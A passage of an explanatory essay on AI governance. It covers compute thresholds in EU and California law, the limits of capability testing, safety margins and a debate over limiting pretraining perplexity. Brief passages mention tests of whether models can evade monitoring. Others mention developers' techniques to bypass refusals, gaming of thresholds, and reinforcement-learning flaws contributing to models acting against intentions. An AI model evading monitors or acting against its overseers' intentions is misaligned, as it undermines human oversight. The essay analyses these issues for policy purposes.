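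In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it affects society. A hospital, for example, has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it benefits from a better model. Their argument is compatible with very fast progress inside laboratories, so METR's findings at Anthropic do little to refute it. It would conflict with a forecast that faster research will transform the economy just as quickly.

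### What would count against each view

Every side's argument depends partly on how laboratories work now. The exponents in Greenblatt's equation describe how experiments are run today. Compute would limit research less if a new method could predict large-scale results from small trials, but it might limit research more if a method let thousands of agents explore at once. Models' weak judgement may also reflect current training, which works best when a computer can check the answer.

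Some observations would help decide between these views. If a laboratory's experiment compute stayed constant while AI labour grew and progress kept accelerating, compute could not be the main limit. Labour could not be the main limit if it multiplied but progress sped up only when experiment compute grew. The case that judgement is the main limit would weaken if models began choosing successful research programmes in areas without quick feedback, or if better choices made no difference at a fixed level of compute. Rapid economic change in organisations that had barely reorganised would be evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view.

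Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But managers would probably answer for the methods they already use, like the researchers in the CSET survey.

A slowdown in compute growth may create a natural experiment on what limits AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, this could end within a few years, when they hold so much of the total that they can grow only as fast as chip production. If AI labour keeps improving while compute grows more slowly, the pace of research will show which of the two mattered more.

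## Safety thresholds set on compute or measured capability

A law or company policy based on a mistaken view of what drives AI progress stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas a forecaster who makes the same mistake can publish a correction. Many AI laws and policies set a threshold above which a developer must take extra precautions. Some thresholds are based on training compute, and others on how a finished model performs in tests. A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute largely determines what a model can do. A capability threshold doesn't need that assumption, but it works only if testers can get a model to do whatever users will later get it to do.

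### The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches.

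According to the preamble to the Act, the count covers all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its test results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods and hardware improve.

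California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers must publish a report on each frontier model they release, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether the definition needs updating.

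### Arguments about counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for setting safety thresholds on compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet. Outsiders can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. The thresholds spare small companies and universities, which can't afford such large runs. Compute also correlates with capability, but imperfectly, so they recommended using it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

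Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the correlation between compute and risk was too unstable to base thresholds on. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a model after training with little extra compute. She suggested thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

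*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers inference compute, which a model uses to produce answers. If users can get better results by using more compute on each answer, a model trained below the threshold may match one trained above it, and measuring training compute will not detect this. Laboratories can also use large amounts of compute to generate good answers from a model, train a new model on them and repeat. Whether the compute used to generate those answers counts toward the threshold depends on the law. The European law's preamble mentions synthetic data, but California's definition does not.

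*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the same problem in laws around the world. Legislators had assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall". (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) The worry about the laws was sound, but the slowdown did not last. OpenAI's figures, discussed below, show pretraining improving steeply in 2026.

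Much of that improvement seems to have come from better methods. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to a pseudonymous forum comment (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), McCandlish confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. If Anthropic counts compute as California does, most of its 2026 models fall below the state's threshold.

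According to the comment, this was bad news for proposed treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest could still be above 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that matching one of the strongest public models would still take about 10^26 FLOP, even with the newest methods. If so, monitoring would still catch the most capable systems, but only by a small margin.

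How quickly a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated depends on how fast methods improve at the scale in question. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. But the MIT experiments suggest that methods improve efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. At those rates, the same tenfold fall would take two and a half years for the largest models and nearly six for small ones. If improvements do depend on scale, compute thresholds would remain effective against people with small computers for longer than the usual average implies.

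### Inventing new methods under a compute cap

Regulators could also cap compute to try to slow the search for better methods as well as the training of large models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how many past inventions could still have been developed under such a cap.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations in pretraining used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one he went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the compute used in all its experiments, and estimated how fast the researchers' hardware was. These are some of the entries:

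| Innovation | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

The last row shows why a cap on operations and a cap on hardware have different effects. Researchers can test ZeRO in moments but need many chips to do it, so a hardware cap could prevent the test even if a cap on operations allowed it. A quarter of the innovations used negligible compute in this way.

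Barnett found that limiting researchers to either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight of Nvidia's H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations he studied. Both caps are extremely strict by current standards, and he concluded that caps alone would probably not slow progress in methods very much. But among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the typical innovation in this group will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and caps near that level might begin to matter.

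The paper describes several limits. Published experiments leave out failed attempts and later checks that an idea holds up at large scale. The list also omits secret methods and everything done after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers under a compute cap would have used their compute more carefully and might have looked for different ideas.

Counting innovations also gives each the same weight, although Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain in efficiency to just two, the Transformer and the 2022 rule for dividing compute. The Transformer would easily have fit under the GPT-2 cap, but the experiments behind the rule included single runs larger than the whole cap. And the list can't include inventions that nobody made because they needed more compute than anyone had. Barnett's study is good evidence that people could still have invented many useful components under a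 cap, but weaker evidence about whether they would have recognised the important ones.

### What a failed test establishes

Capability thresholds avoid these problems because they are based on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name the dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

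If the model makes no difference, the test shows that the participants got no help from this version of the model in the time they had. Someone with better tools or more patience might still get help, so the result does not show the limit of what the model can do.

Small budgets make this worse. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. The chance that testers see at least one success in ten attempts is

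1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

so they will probably report that the model can't do it. A user who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed, provided that the attempts are independent and the user can tell which one worked. For some tasks, such as breaking into a computer, success is obvious. For others, such as designing a pathogen, checking may be the hardest part.

Testers may also lack the access they need. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post about the model's release, inferred that the UK's AI institute had received only shallow access. Anthropic had its own techniques for getting the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and apparently kept them for internal use. The post argued that outside testers could easily miss an ability that users later find, because users have much more time and can use techniques invented after the test.

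### Gains without retraining

In their 2023 paper *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such gains. They surveyed techniques for improving a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing among several answers, and programs that break a task into steps. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement on a benchmark. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use these techniques typically took less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

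Those estimates are old, and they come from benchmarks chosen to show each technique at its best. But they reveal a gap in the compute rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A change that uses 1% of that compute falls far below the threshold, regardless of its effect on the model's abilities.

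The UK AI Security Institute has since measured the effect of inference compute on a dangerous skill. In a 2026 study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its researchers had models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which would occupy a human expert for about 14 hours. These are the average numbers of steps completed, with two results from the institute's later evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview:

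| Model | Tokens allowed | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

With the smaller token budget, 18 months of new models added about eight completed steps of the attack. Raising the budget tenfold for the same model added another six, which would take more than a year of new models at that rate. Raising the budget takes no special skill, and the researchers saw no plateau at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

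The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so these scores may exaggerate what the models could do to a well-protected company. They still show that a cyber score means little without its token budget. The setup also matters. OpenAI found that its model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning.

### Safety margins and retesting

Because of this uncertainty, companies act before a model reaches the dangerous level and test again later. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and at least every three months. It also required a safety buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress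 in fine-tuning.

A safety margin measured in effective compute works well if the next model is a larger version of the last one. It is harder to apply when someone finds a new way to train or run the same model, because nobody knows in advance how much effective compute the new method adds.

Later frameworks depend less on such multiples. Google DeepMind sets alert levels meant to warn it that a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework asks testers to use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for a risk report every three to six months. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for later improvements. It also asks them to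 update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

Six months is a long time at the current pace. If time horizons double every d months, they rise over t months by a factor of

2^(t/d)

METR estimated in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so over six months they rise by 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2-fold. Suppose a company decides that a model with a 40-hour horizon needs stronger protections. To be sure of acting in time, it has to set an alert at 40 hours divided by the expected rise:

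| Time between tests | Alert level if horizons double every 7 months | Alert level if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| 12 months | 12 hours | 4 hours |

A company that based its alert on the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025 would wait to act until a model reached a 22-hour horizon. It could measure 21 hours, do nothing, and have a model with a 67-hour horizon six months later. Testing every new model before anyone uses it would reduce this risk, since most of the rise comes from new models. Testing at fixed intervals matters more for models that people keep fine-tuning or equipping with new tools.

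The table also assumes that the pace stays constant between tests. If a new method suddenly doubles the horizon on top of the expected growth, the six-month alert has to be set at about 6 hours instead of 13. The pace has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models arrived. A margin based on the earlier trend would not have allowed for this speedup.

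### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure somewhere between compute and capability in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman. The essay supports both building smarter AI and limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Because the limits would change over time, Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the essay as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

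The proposed yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Laboratories should therefore compare how well their models predict text they have not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. This is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

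overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the right token a typical probability of about 40%, and the mathematical model about 47%. Small differences in the loss can therefore accompany very large differences in what a model can do, and nobody has a formula that connects the two.

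Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as a safety threshold, because it stays the same when a better pretraining method lets a laboratory reach the same loss with a third of the compute. A limit on perplexity would have applied to the Claude models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

Perplexity is harder to compare between companies, though. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that scores depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. OpenAI's own sample of unseen text was small, and Toby Ord suspected that the shape of its curve might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted that, but he pointed out that the curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful.

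### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had also co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the main evidence, which compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

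| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its capability but not an upper bound.

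Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining. He and Kaplan seem to disagree mainly about how much that matters for a limit. The table is strong evidence for Kaplan's side, because its largest gain came with almost no change in loss. But the table covers only a few models, and better pretraining may still determine how far reinforcement learning can go.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two further objections. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic said it had evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments had contributed to recent incidents.

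*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains one. Auditors would notice that trick, but it may be unclear whether a subtler change to training is an attempt to cheat.

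Larsen and colleagues also point out that researchers would keep inventing better methods that their companies could not fully use. The limit would in effect deliberately build up latent scalability, and capabilities could jump if a company broke the agreement or a rival stole the ideas. They still support the limit, because they think a delay is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer to restrict work on new pretraining methods too. They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on perplexity alone would not work for long.

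Kaplan proposed three other measures: a capability score taken after training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would check them. According to Faisal, these measures would fit with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for laboratories to wait a set number of days before using a new model for AI research. The measures do cover reinforcement learning, but the first two, unlike perplexity, depend on how hard the testers try to elicit the model's abilities. A capability score varies with the budget and tools, and a model that fails to evade a monitor in a test might succeed with more attempts.

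### Thresholds set too low

Allowing for every imaginable gain can also trigger precautions too early. The company that wants to act before a model reaches a 40-hour horizon might allow 3.2-fold for six months of progress, double that in case its testers missed something, and triple it again in case of a new method. The total margin would be 19-fold, which puts the alert at about two hours. METR measured GPT-5 at slightly more than two hours in August 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on its newer tasks. The company would have started its precautions well over a year too early. The money may be well spent if the precautions consist of better security, but the loss is considerable if they keep a useful model from doctors or programmers.

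Something like this happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. When it released the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions. The delay did little harm, and caution may have been reasonable given what people knew then, but the danger depended on abilities the model did not have. Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. That choice is easier to defend because the uncertainty came from test results.

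Compute thresholds can also be too low when larger models are not more capable. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Meta's largest protein model predicted the effects of mutations no better than much smaller ones, although larger biological models were supposed to be more dangerous. For that ability, a compute threshold would have singled out the wrong model.

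Fixed compute thresholds also cover a growing number of ordinary models as compute gets cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If most of them are unremarkable by then, regulators will spend their time on paperwork for harmless systems. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run would capture a much steadier number of models each year. But as that threshold rises, it could exempt a model that is still as dangerous as when it was new.

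Testers can replace some of the guesswork with measurement by running the same test at several budgets and with several sets of tools. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, as it was in the simulated cyberattack, the company has a reason to set a wide margin and a rough idea of how wide. If the score stays flat across very different setups, a smaller margin is easier to justify, though an untried method could still raise the score by more than that margin allows.
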